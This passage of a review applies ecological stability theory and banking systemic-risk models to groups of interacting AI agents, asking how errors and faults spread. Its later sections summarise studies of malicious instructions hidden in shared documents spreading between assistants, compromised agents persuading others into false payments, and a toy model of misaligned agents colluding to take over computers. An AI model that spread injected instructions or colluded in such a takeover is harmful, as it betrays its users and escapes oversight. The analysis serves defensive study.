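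Local stability is also a narrow definition of stability. McCann lists several others, including how much populations vary over time and how quickly they recover. A locally unstable community doesn't necessarily collapse, because its populations may fluctuate indefinitely within limits. Many field experiments measure the total mass of all species, which can stay fairly constant while individual populations rise and fall. May's criterion doesn't predict the outcome of such experiments, but researchers still use it for its original purpose. *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability* (2026) uses it to mark the point at which a model of microbial communities can no longer settle at an equilibrium.

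### The 2026 re-examination

*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) addresses May's question without random matrices. The method, which dates from 1892, is to look for a measure of the total disturbance that always shrinks. If one exists, the system is stable. This works for a particular web as well as for a random one, and each species can have its own level of self-regulation.

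The simplest measure of a disturbance is the sum of the squared deviations from equilibrium. Thorne splits each predator–prey pair into an exchange and an imbalance. If the prey's effect on the predator is +0.8 and the predator's effect on the prey is −0.6, the exchange is 0.7 and the imbalance is 0.1, half the difference between their sizes. The exchange moves the disturbance from one species to the other without changing the total. Only the imbalances can make the total grow, and they can't if their combined effect is smaller than the weakest self-regulation among the species.

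This helps explain Allesina and Tang's exception. If the two effects in every pair are exactly equal and opposite, there is no imbalance, and a web of any size is stable.

But imbalances also accumulate as a web grows, unless something keeps them small. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, webs with randomly chosen predator–prey strengths pass Thorne's simplest test only up to about 55 species. Webs of 55 to 302 species are still locally stable, but some disturbances grow before they fade. For May's random links, this temporary growth begins at about 20 species. Thorne presents the method as a way to find which structures let large systems stay stable, and says it does not negate May's results.

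### What the quantities would mean for AI systems

Allesina and Tang note that their criteria hold for any system of differential equations at an equilibrium. May himself later turned to the stability of banking systems. If a group of AI agents has a normal state to which it tends to return, such as steady prices in a market, the four quantities could have the following counterparts:

| Quantity | Possible meaning among AI agents |
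|---|---|
| S | The number of agents that affect one another |
| C | The share of possible connections through which one agent's output changes another's behavior |
| σ | How strongly an agent reacts to a change in another's output |
| d | How quickly an agent returns to normal on its own, for instance by rechecking the original documents |

Correction resembles a predator–prey link. When one agent reviews code that another writes, more errors lead to more objections, which reduce the errors. In a market, an agent that buys an asset when its price falls below its value has a similar effect on one that is selling.

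Imitation resembles mutualism. If two agents each revise their estimates toward the other's, an error that raises one estimate also raises the other, which then supports the original error. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, for example, agents take on a fraction λ of their peers' average loss. The combined pull of an agent's peers is λ and self-regulation is 1, so the system is stable as long as λ is below 1. Even then, losses can be much larger than without imitation.

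Correction may help less if it arrives late. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which delays between cause and effect tended to destabilize a community. A reviewer working from an old version of the code could likewise "fix" an error that the writer has already removed.

Whether more links destabilize a group of agents also depends on how much weight each agent gives each peer. May kept σ fixed as links were added. Suppose instead that each agent divides a total weight of 1 equally among its peers, and that the effects have random signs. With four peers, each link has a strength of 0.25 and σ√(SC) is 0.5. With 100 peers, each link has a strength of 0.01 and σ√(SC) is 0.1. Extra links make this system more stable because each agent averages more influences and reacts less to each one.

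The theory does not cover some of the failures that matter most for AI. A one-way chain of models has no loops, so it is locally stable if each model is, meaning that its output returns to normal once someone fixes the first model. But an error can still grow as it passes along the chain. If each model doubles any error it receives, a mistake in the first of five models is 16 times as large by the end.

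The criterion can also miss sudden reactions. A trading agent with a loss limit may ignore a small drop in price and sell everything after a larger one. The market would then recover from every small disturbance, as local stability requires, but a large one could still start a cascade.

### Why nobody can yet apply the formula

No one appears to have published measurements of S, C, σ and d for a working population of language-model agents. In principle, researchers could slightly change one agent's output and record how much each of the others reacts. They could estimate d by holding the other agents' outputs fixed, disturbing one agent, and timing its return to normal.

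These quantities may change before researchers can measure them. Agents can choose which tools and other agents to call while they work, so C may change from one task to the next. Providers update their models, which can alter σ. Measuring reactions also requires a common unit. Researchers can measure a trade in dollars, but they have no obvious way to compare a change in a contract summary with a change in a piece of code. Many agents also have no equilibrium, because they do one job and stop.

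For now, the theory is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating a safe number of agents. It suggests, for example, that adding ten agents that imitate each other is riskier than adding ten that correct each other. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that real food webs could be stable only if most of their species regulated themselves strongly, so a few strongly self-regulating agents might not stabilize a large group.

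### Adding members and adding alternatives

S is the number of interacting members, whether or not they differ. A hundred interacting copies of one model have an S of 100, and so do a hundred interacting agents that run on five providers' models. Replacing some of the copies with another provider's model doesn't change S, and it doesn't change C if the new agents keep the same connections.

A backup model adds no new feedback if it stays disconnected from the main model until the main model fails. Similarly, adding 10 species with no links to a web of 40 doesn't change the stability of the original 40. May's result therefore doesn't count against keeping alternatives available, such as a contract with a second provider. It becomes relevant when a company runs both models at once and lets each act on the other's output.

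Differences between interacting agents can stabilize a group if they make the agents react in different directions. Suppose each of 100 agents responds to about ten others, every link has a strength of 0.2, and self-regulation is 1. If all the agents follow each other, the effects on each one add up to about 2, which exceeds self-regulation, so the group is unstable. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel to about 0.63, and the group is stable with the same number of agents and links. Buying models from several providers would produce this benefit only if the models reacted differently, and in the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, they often did not.

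## Ecological data: which kind of diversity stabilizes

A meadow can yield about the same amount of hay every year even though the yield of each grass species varies. Many field studies measure how steady such totals are, which May's criterion doesn't predict. The totals are usually steadier in more diverse communities.

In these studies, stability usually means a total's average over time divided by its standard deviation. A meadow that averages 100 tons of hay a year with a standard deviation of 20 tons has a stability of 5.

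### How a total can be steadier than its parts

Suppose two grasses each yield 50 tons in an average year with a standard deviation of 20, so each has a stability of 2.5. Together they average 100 tons, but the stability of the total depends on the correlation between them:

| Correlation between the grasses | Standard deviation of the total | Stability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.5 |
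| 0 | 28 | 3.5 |
| −0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | The total never varies |

If the grasses vary independently, a bad year for one is often a normal or good year for the other, and the total is steadier than either. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect, after the benefit of owning different stocks. If the correlation is negative, one grass tends to rise as the other falls, a pattern called compensatory dynamics. A drought might kill one grass and leave more light for the other, or one might grow best in wet years and the other in dry ones.

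A positive correlation between species leaves a variance floor, as it does for language models, but a negative one can remove the variation.

The portfolio effect also depends on how a species' variability changes when it becomes less common. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, considers N equally common species that share the space one species used to fill. If the variance of a species is proportional to its abundance raised to the power z, and the species vary independently, then:

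Stability of the total, compared with one species alone = N^((z−1)/2)

Stability of each species, compared with living alone = N^(z/2−1)

Most measured values of z lie between 1 and 2. In that range, adding species makes the total more stable but each species less stable. With 16 species and a z of 1.6, the total is 2.3 times as stable as a single species would be, but each species is 43% less stable than it would be alone.

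Yachi and Loreau's 1999 insurance hypothesis holds that, in a changing environment, a community with more species is more likely to include some that still do well when conditions harm the others. It predicts that the community's total productivity will vary less as species are added. Average productivity may also rise, because the species best suited to current conditions can do most of the growing.

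The insurance works only if species respond differently to the same change. In *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities*, Gonzalez and Loreau (2009) review a standard group of models in which how much the total varies depends on how the species respond to the environment, while competition and the number of species have little influence.

### The grassland experiments

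Tilman's group has studied grassland at Cedar Creek, Minnesota, since the 1980s. An early study covered 207 plots in which nitrogen fertilizer had changed the number of plant species. Plots with more species resisted the severe drought of 1988 better, and their total plant mass varied less from year to year. But the fertilizer could also have affected stability in other ways, which statistical adjustments can't fully rule out.

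Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) report a stronger test in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*. Researchers sowed 168 plots, each nine meters by nine, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species. They drew each plot's species at random from a pool of 18 to separate the effect of the number of species from the effect of particular species. They weeded the plots several times a year and, every August from 1996 to 2005, clipped and weighed strips of vegetation. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade.

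The plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than those with one. Individual species were less stable in the more diverse plots, as Tilman's formulas predict. With the measured z of 1.6, the formula gives a gain of about 130% from averaging alone. The actual gain was probably smaller because real species differ in abundance and share the same weather.

Tilman and colleagues attribute the gain to the portfolio effect and to higher production. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had on average 180% more plant mass than plots with one, which raises stability because average mass is the numerator of the stability ratio. They found no evidence that compensation between species increased with diversity. In the earlier study, compensation canceled about a fifth of the species' combined variance, but it strengthened with diversity in only one of the four fields and weakened in the other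 three.

Short experiments can produce different results. In another experiment, which Tilman and colleagues discuss, researchers imposed an eight-week drought, and diverse plots lost the same proportion of their plant mass as less diverse ones.

*Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* (Wagg, Roscher and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 17 years of data from the separate Jena Experiment in Germany. Here too, plots with more species had steadier total biomass but less steady individual species.

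### Compensation in nature

Outside experiments, species in the same place often rise and fall together. Gonzalez and Loreau describe a 2007 survey of 41 plant and animal datasets in which positive relationships between species' abundances were far more common than negative ones. They caution that yearly totals can hide compensation, in which one species increases as another declines. In Lake Constance, for example, plankton compensated for each other within a year but rose and fell together over other periods.

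A newer study of land animals, *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* (Picó, Almaraz and Godoy, 2026), supports the main finding. It compiled records of 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles, each covering at least ten years. Species' populations rose and fell together more than nearly independent populations would, because they responded to the same environmental changes. Communities with more species still had steadier totals, mainly because the fluctuations of individual species averaged out.

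Language models are more like these animals than the compensating grasses, because the models' errors are usually positively correlated. Averaging can therefore help, down to the variance floor, but there is little reason to expect one provider's model to improve when another's gets worse.

### Food webs built from field data

Plants in a meadow mostly compete, but members of a food web also eat each other, which is closer to the situation May analyzed. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction on 116 food webs from the sea, fresh water and land. The webs came from Ecopath, a modeling system that fisheries scientists use to combine data on diets, biomass and growth. Each had 6 to 54 groups of species.

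Jacquet and colleagues turned each web into a community matrix. They had no data on self-regulation, so they set it to zero and compared how strongly the links alone would push each web away from equilibrium. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, connectance, or the variation in interaction strength.

To find out why, Jacquet and colleagues scrambled one feature of the webs at a time while keeping those three quantities the same. Real webs have many weak links and a few strong ones. When they replaced this pattern with a normal distribution, the webs became much less stable and May's relationship appeared, with complexity explaining 64% of the differences in stability. Breaking the relationship between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also made the webs less stable, and complexity then explained 20% of the differences.

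The arrangement of who eats whom and the concentration of strong links near the bottom of the web also helped stability but did not hide May's relationship. Webs with more species and links tended to have less variation in interaction strength, which kept their overall complexity down.

The benefit of weak links may not carry over to larger networks. In Allesina and Tang's calculations for large predator–prey webs, fewer weak links raised the stability limit. Jacquet and colleagues suspect that the distribution of link strengths mattered so much in their data because the webs were small, and groups of two to five species often determined whether a whole web was stable.

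### 46,880 simulated food webs

Jacquet and colleagues tested only the links between species, so their field data could not show what happens when species respond differently to a disturbance. Danet, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability*, varied both the links and the differences in response in 46,880 simulations.

Each simulation began with 10 to 60 species and a connectance between 0.02 and 0.38. Plants grew, animals gained mass by eating, and every species lost mass to predators or natural death. Random environmental changes made each species' death rate fluctuate. Danet and colleagues set the correlation, ρ, between these fluctuations from 0 to 1 and defined response diversity as 1−ρ. At a response diversity of zero, all species' death rates rose and fell together. The simulations ran for at least 2,000 time steps, and the results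 come from the last 500. Some species died out during the simulations, leaving a median of 13.

They then estimated the overall effect of each feature on the stability of total biomass. The table shows the change in stability, in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, when a feature increases by one standard deviation:

| Feature | Change in the stability of the total |
|---|---|
| Size of the environmental fluctuations | −0.80 |
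| Response diversity | +0.36 |
| Number of species | +0.08 |
| Average level in the food chain | +0.08 |
| Connectance | −0.06 |
| Average interaction strength | −0.02 |

Response diversity mattered more than four times as much as the number of species, though that ratio depends partly on how widely the simulations varied each.

With enough response diversity, adding species could make the total steadier. Without any, adding species always made the total less steady, whatever the structure of the web, because individual populations became slightly less steady and averaging can't help when every species suffers at the same time.

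Higher connectance and longer food chains each weakened this benefit and could reverse it. Danet and colleagues suggest that feeding links make species fluctuate together, for example when a predator reduces several kinds of prey at once. The researchers were surprised that stronger interactions instead increased the benefit of extra species.

The simulations also separated the steadiness of individual species from the extent to which their fluctuations cancel:

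Stability of the total = stability of the species × asynchrony

Asynchrony is the sum of the species' standard deviations divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the two independent grasses, it is 40/28, or 1.4, and multiplying it by each grass's stability of 2.5 gives the total's stability of 3.5. In the simulated webs, the stability of individual species had a larger effect than asynchrony (0.90 compared with 0.57). An organization could likewise gain more from a more reliable model than from a more varied group of models, as the simulated employers did in Kim and colleagues' study.

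Most of the asynchrony came from averaging different responses to the environment, and less from interactions between species. But Danet and colleagues gave every pair of species the same correlation and never made it negative, so the simulations don't show how much opposite responses could help. The disturbances also affected only death rates.

### Diversity and sparse links in the sea

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, examined 217 marine food webs, also built with Ecopath. Each web had 6 to 81 groups, and the species within a group share the same predators and prey. The researchers assessed local stability and also simulated a 25% rise in every group's death rate for ten years. They measured what they call resistance, which is how little biomass changed, and resilience, which is how far it recovered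 within a year after the disturbance ended.

Overall, the number of groups had no clear effect on resistance or resilience. But webs with more groups tended to have lower connectance, and webs with lower connectance resisted the disturbance better and recovered faster. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that diversity helps indirectly, when it comes with sparser links.

In the marine study, diversity was directly associated with lower local stability, unlike in the study by Jacquet and colleagues. The results may differ because the marine study accounted for several features of the webs at once and covered only the sea. It also compared existing webs, so it can't show that removing links from a particular web would make it more stable.

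More feeding links can help species survive if they give predators alternative prey. *Persistence Increases with Diversity and Connectance in Trophic Metacommunities* (Gravel, Canard and colleagues, 2011) models species that spread between patches of habitat and sometimes die out locally. A predator can settle in a patch if it finds at least one kind of prey there. If a patch has ten prey species and the predator eats each with a probability of 0.1, the chance that it finds food is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Raising the probability to 0.2 increases the chance to 89%. In simulated webs, more species survived across the landscape when diversity and connectance were higher. In webs based on 175 real food webs, survival increased with diversity but not with connectance.

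The effect of a link therefore depends on what the link does. A company that can send a task to any of five models has alternatives, like a predator with five kinds of prey, but a company that sends the task through all five in turn needs all of them to work.

### Why a count of providers is a poor stand-in

The number of species did predict stability in the Minnesota experiment, and the way the researchers chose the species helps explain why. Their pool had four warm-season grasses, four cool-season grasses, four legumes, four other herbs and two woody plants. A plot with 16 of the 18 species had to include all four non-woody types, so adding species also added plants that grew in different ways.

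Adding providers doesn't guarantee the same variety. The Minnesota researchers drew species at random from a varied pool, whereas a company that buys the best model from each provider may get models that make similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found. Averaging ten equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the error variance by only 18%, compared with 50% for two models with independent errors.

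Response diversity also depends on the disturbance. Gonzalez and Loreau describe an experiment in which researchers acidified one basin of Little Rock Lake. The acid nearly eliminated some small crustaceans that were most common in winter, and the remaining animals then varied more with the seasons. The species vulnerable to acid had been protecting the community against seasonal change. A company that drops a provider because its model handles long documents badly might similarly lose the only model that resists a certain kind of malicious prompt.

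A company could measure response diversity directly by giving all its models the same disturbance, such as a corrupted document or a sudden price drop, and comparing how each model's behavior changes. Tieman and Markou measured differences in ordinary writing, which are at best an indirect sign of response diversity.

### Where the analogy fails

Ecologists can study only the food webs that still exist. Unstable ones may have lost species or changed long before anyone recorded them. Jacquet and colleagues think the stabilizing pattern of many weak links developed as communities gained consumers with increasingly broad diets. AI markets are a few years old and have not gone through comparable selection. Their pattern of links could be closer to that of the scrambled webs, in which complexity did reduce stability, than to that of the real ones.

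Stabilizing effects can also take a long time to develop. In the Jena Experiment, diversity's effect on stability strengthened over roughly the first decade. Wagg and colleagues could link asynchrony to species making better use of resources together only in the final five-year period. Feng and colleagues warn that the reorganization needed for diversity to help can take decades in nature. Companies often replace their models within a year, so a group of agents may change before its members have adjusted to each other.

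Plants can sometimes avoid competition by using different resources, which makes them less alike. Competition could instead make AI models more alike, because companies often compete on the same benchmarks and train their models on similar data.

A steady total is not always the right goal, either. A ton of one grass can replace a ton of another, but reading one contract correctly doesn't make up for misreading another. The grassland results apply best where outputs add up or average out, as in a combined forecast. They are less reassuring for a customer who depends on one model, because individual species became less steady as the total became steadier.

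Finally, attacks on AI models differ from droughts because an attacker can look for a weakness that most models share. The attacker can test prompts on many models and use one that works on all of them. Models that respond differently to ordinary disturbances could therefore still fail together in an attack.

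## How links between institutions and agents spread or absorb failure

Robert May, who derived the stability criterion for food webs, later studied the banking system with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) uses deliberately simple models to show how every bank can become safer while the system becomes more fragile.

### Five banks and five assets

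Suppose there are five banks and five kinds of asset. Each asset independently has a 1% chance of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, the probability that all five fail together is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

If every bank instead divides its money equally among the five assets, the banks are identical, so they all survive or all fail. For N banks and N assets that each fail with probability e, Haldane and May give the chance of failure as:

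P(all fail) = (Ne)ᴺ / N!

For five banks, the probability of failure is 0.05⁵/120, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Each bank is nearly four million times less likely to fail than before, but all five are about 26 times as likely to fail together.

The formula holds if each asset's final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bank fails when its holdings average less than 0.01. Suppose four assets end at 0.005 and the fifth at 0.025. If each of five banks holds a different asset, four fail and one survives. If every bank holds equal shares of all five assets, each bank's holdings average 0.009 and all five banks fail.

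Both probabilities of joint failure are so small that other dangers would matter more. For example, if a recession had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining all five assets, joint failure would be about equally likely under both arrangements. Mixing can also make each bank less safe. Suppose a failed asset becomes worthless and a bank fails if it loses more than 15% of its money. A bank that holds the mix loses 20% when any one asset fails, so all five banks fail together with probability 4.9%.

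Haldane and May do not discuss AI, but organizations that buy several models could face a similar trade-off. The table returns to five organizations whose models are each wrong on 10% of cases, with independent errors, and adds the option of a shared panel:

| | Each organization uses a different model | All use the same single model | All take a majority vote of the same five models |
|---|---|---|---|
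| A given organization is wrong | 10% | 10% | 0.86% |
| All five organizations are wrong | 0.001% | 10% | 0.86% |
| Average number of wrong organizations per case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The shared panel prevents most errors, but each remaining error affects all five organizations at once. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile, but not for someone who needs at least one of the five to be right. Real models' errors are correlated, which would make both the benefit and the drawback smaller. Because a few companies supply most models, organizations that each buy from all the leading providers will end up with nearly the same panel.

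### Loans, asset prices and funding

When a bank fails, its losses can spread to others through unpaid loans, falling asset prices or withdrawn funding. Haldane and May find that extra links between banks have a different effect in each case.

Suppose every bank has assets of 100, of which it has lent 80 to customers and 20 to other banks. It has also borrowed 20 from other banks, and its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is 4. One bank then loses 20 on its customers' loans. Its capital absorbs 4, and if depositors get their money back first, the banks that lent to it lose the remaining 16. If it borrowed equally from two banks, each loses 8 and fails, but if it borrowed equally from five, each loses 3.2 and survives.

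More links reduce each lender's loss, but they can also cause more banks to fail. If every bank had capital of only 2, all five lenders would fail after losing 3.6 each. With two lenders, only two banks would fail at this stage. In Haldane and May's model, extra links make a failure less likely to spread through loans but increase the number of banks that fail if it does.

When a bank fails and sells its assets, their price drops, which can harm other banks that own them, even those that never lent to the failed bank. If each failure lowers the value of customer loans by 0.5%, the six failures above cost every other bank 2.4, which is more than its capital of 2, so the whole system collapses. This loss grows with each failure, and Haldane and May consider it almost certainly more important than unpaid loans.

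Funding disappears when nervous banks stop lending to each other. A bank whose lenders want their money back needs cash, so it calls in its own loans, and the banks that owed it money do the same. Extra links between banks do not dilute this pressure. Many people regarded this loss of funding as the most important channel in the crisis that began in 2007.

A false statement usually spreads among AI agents more like a price drop than a loan loss. Lenders split a loan loss, so each loses half as much when there are ten of them instead of five, but a wrong figure is just as wrong for each agent that receives it, however many do. Agents that trade can also pass on losses through actual prices, as they did in the market that Ross and colleagues simulated.

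### The reproduction number

The branching ratio is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R. If each AI agent has ten contacts and a 0.15 chance of passing a fault to each one, R is 1.5.

Now suppose the agents run on m equally common models and choose their contacts without regard to model. A fault suits one of the models, and t is how well it works on the others by comparison. Then:

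R = contacts × chance of passing on the fault × [1/m + (1 − 1/m)t]

The table uses the same 0.15 chance throughout:

| Population | R | Share of agents a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ten contacts | 1.5 | 58% |
| Four models, ten contacts, fault works on only one (t = 0) | 0.375 | No large outbreak |
| Four models, ten contacts, fault works 60% as well on the others (t = 0.6) | 1.05 | About 9% |
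| Four models, 15 contacts, t = 0.6 | 1.58 | About 60% |

Using four models with nothing in common limits the spread of a fault very effectively. One that starts in the vulnerable model reaches only 1.6 agents on average, including the first. If the fault also partly works on the other models, much of that protection is lost, and five extra contacts per agent are enough to remove the rest.

Adding more models cannot always make up for this. R stays above contacts × chance × t however many models there are. With t at 0.6, that lower limit is 0.9 for 10 contacts but 1.35 for 15, so no number of models could stop the fault from spreading in the more connected population.

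The formula also assumes that agents mix freely. If each agent's ten contacts all run the same model it does, R within the vulnerable group is still 1.5. The presence of other models then doesn't slow the fault's spread within that group, though the fault can't leave it.

### How often agents adopt each other's errors

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, used six copies of Grok 4.3 to test how extra contacts affect the spread of a false claim. One copy started with the claim and sent it to two, four or five others. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them adopted it, which is one third of the recipients each time.

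That constant third came from the design of the experiment. Each agent also had a private source with a stated reliability, and the model always accepted whichever source was rated more reliable. Two of the six private sources were rated lower than the false claim. The experiment therefore confirms that more contacts lead to more adoptions, but it doesn't show how readily models accept false claims in ordinary work. In the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues followed to the end, going from four contacts to five didn't change the final number of agents that adopted the claim.

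Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, adding contacts weakens each link and leaves R unchanged. For example, an agent that can send only ten messages a day can't influence 20 others as strongly as it could influence ten.

Agents also need links to correct each other. Niu and colleagues calculate that if 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and vote with their neighbors, each needs 16 neighbors to reach 90% accuracy. In their example, if agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbors and stays below 1 with up to 24. If they adopt two thirds, R is 1.28 with 16 neighbors, so any network with enough links to reach 90% accuracy also lets a false claim spread.

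This conflict may be less severe in practice, because the calculation treats voting and spreading as separate processes. An agent that took a majority vote of 17 opinions would rarely accept a claim just because one neighbor made it. But the calculation also assumes independent errors. If errors are correlated, each extra neighbor adds less accuracy but still gives false claims another route to spread.

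Small groups of agents can absorb most errors that start with one agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) arranged agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote, and asked them questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Adding an error to the information that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding one to a single agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

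In this experiment, a shared error was much more damaging than one that had to spread, partly because it reached more agents directly and left fewer with correct information that could challenge it. Yu and colleagues used only Alibaba's Qwen models, so their results don't show whether agents from several providers would have rejected the shared error more often.

Errors that get through can pass through several steps before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between the original fault and the visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and an action based on that belief followed. In one system, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. Because the study examined only failed runs, it doesn't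 show how often agents catch such errors in time.

How readily an agent accepts an error depends heavily on its model. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put one misinformed agent into three-agent debates. On one dataset, agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent switched to its answer 32% of the time if they ran on Llama 3.3 70B and 10% of the time if they ran on GLM-4.7-Flash. If those rates held for agents with eight contacts each, R would be about 2.6 for Llama and 0.8 for GLM. Replacing a model that switches too readily everywhere it is used could therefore stop an error that mixing models might only slow. Both models adopted an ordinary peer's answer more often than the misinformed agent's (39% for Llama and 26% for GLM), so neither accepted answers indiscriminately, though the difference for Llama could be chance.

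Debate tends to reinforce whatever most agents believed at the start. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Correlated errors make wrong majorities more common, so models that share weaknesses are less able to correct each other.

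Telling agents to prioritize accuracy may not keep them from abandoning correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often.

### Do faults cross between providers' models?

Direct measurements of t between different providers' models are scarce. The closest evidence comes from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which paired Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the same Llama model with Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Agents in the mixed teams gave in to their peers about as often as agents in single-model teams. If that were generally true, t would be close to 1 for ordinary mistakes, and buying from several providers would do little to stop those mistakes from spreading.

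The mixed teams were also less accurate than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard math problems, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% after debating, compared with 58.8% for a team of Qwen agents. The mixed team included a weaker model, so this doesn't show that variety itself does harm. *SLMJury* (2026) found a smaller loss when all the models came from one provider. A strong Qwen model that debated with two weaker ones did 3.3 percentage points worse than it did alone. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may defend correct answers better.

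*Contagion Networks* (2026) studied preferences instead of factual errors, measuring how much each agent's preferences changed those of the others. It concluded that whether a preference spread depended on how the agents were linked, not just on the variety of models.

An attacker's instructions may spread between different models less easily than an ordinary mistake, because the attacker often adapts them to one model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated populations of 30 personal assistants that never contacted each other directly but whose users shared documents. Malicious instructions hidden in a few documents eventually reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. An assistant that was compromised early went on to compromise 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as clean assistants became scarce.

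Every population ran on a single model, so the study didn't test whether an attack could cross from one model to another. The researchers developed the attack separately for each of four models. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 test jobs, and the researchers abandoned a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost. A mixed population could therefore be more expensive to attack. But an attacker who could afford it might prepare a version for each model, and the formula for R, which assumes a single fault, would then overstate the protection from mixing models.

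The number of transmissions also varies widely between assistants. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of compromised assistants did not pass the instructions on, while the 20% that spread them most caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their population. Banking networks are similarly uneven, with a few large banks connected to many small ones. Where an organization uses a different model may therefore matter as much as how many models it has. Using a resistant model for one widely read assistant would probably block more transmissions than using it for several that few others read.

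### Common risk without a common model

Even if no fault could cross between models, agents could still suffer losses together if they defer to each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee simulate this with agents that all run on different models and whose own losses average 0.15. Each agent also takes on a fraction of its peers' average loss. This fraction is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average total loss per agent is therefore 0.167 in calm conditions and 0.375 under stress.

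In a very large population, the worst 5% of occasions consist of the 3% with stress and another 2% that are calm. The average loss over them is 0.292 (0.6 × 0.375 for stress + 0.4 × 0.167 for calm), compared with 0.173 over all occasions. Adding agents or models does not shrink this gap of 0.119, because all the agents become more deferential at the same time. If λ were constant, the gap would disappear, because interaction would raise the average loss without making the loss vary between occasions.

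Dividing the agents into groups that don't influence each other reduces the gap. In the simulation, the gap was 0.121 with one group, 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Nagaraj and Lee call this a weak control because halving the gap takes about four times as many groups, though 16 groups still remove about four fifths of it. The simulation has a more serious limitation, which is that it assumes each group has its own calm and stressful periods. If a market panic affected every group at once, separating them would not reduce the gap.

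No one has yet tested whether λ rises under stress. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that repeated a classic study of herding, in which traders must decide whether to trust their own information or follow the crowd. Language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the financial professionals in the original study. This suggests that λ is low in ordinary conditions.

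When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximize profit, the models began to follow the crowd when it was profitable, though they still passed up most of those opportunities. Companies that give different models the same instructions could therefore make them more alike in how much they defer to others. A similar experiment with tight deadlines or conflicting information could test whether λ rises under stress.

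### Persuasion as a second route

Agents can spread harm by persuading each other as well as through technical faults. A compromised agent might give another agent a convincing but false reason to make a payment, which the second agent would then make using its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee show that a network that is safe from each route alone can still be unsafe when the two are combined.

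Suppose that technical faults have a reproduction number of 0.8 and persuasion has one of 0.4, so each would die out by itself. If an agent compromised by either route can spread harm by both, the numbers add up to 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. Checking only the technical connections would miss this risk.

The result depends on whether a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, only the larger of the two numbers matters, and since that is 0.8, the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think the two numbers should usually be added together when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.

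Provider diversity may protect less against persuasion than against technical attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a technical attack exploits a particular system and often fails on others, whereas a persuasive message exploits the task. A fake notice that a supplier has changed its bank account could mislead any model that pays invoices. How well such messages work across models is an open question. Separating the agents' technical systems into groups, a common remedy, also offers little protection if messages can still pass between the groups and each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average through persuasion alone (a reproduction number above 1).

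Warning agents may limit the spread of failure where diversity does not. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that goals and ideologies could spread through groups of agents by open persuasion, but not to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. A warning makes an agent less likely to accept a message, and it doesn't require changing the agent's model or contacts.

Tests of a few agents can miss dangers that appear only in large groups. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a toy model to show that misaligned agents collaborating to take over computers could die out below a critical number but multiply above it.

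Nagaraj and Lee note that agents' losses can rise and fall together because the agents share a hidden weakness, because a fault spreads between them or because they imitate each other. The losses alone may not show which cause is at work. An organization whose agents failed on the same day could address the wrong cause by replacing half of them with another provider's model. To tell the causes apart, it could change which agents can message each other and check whether their losses still move together.

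## Markets in which different language models trade with one another

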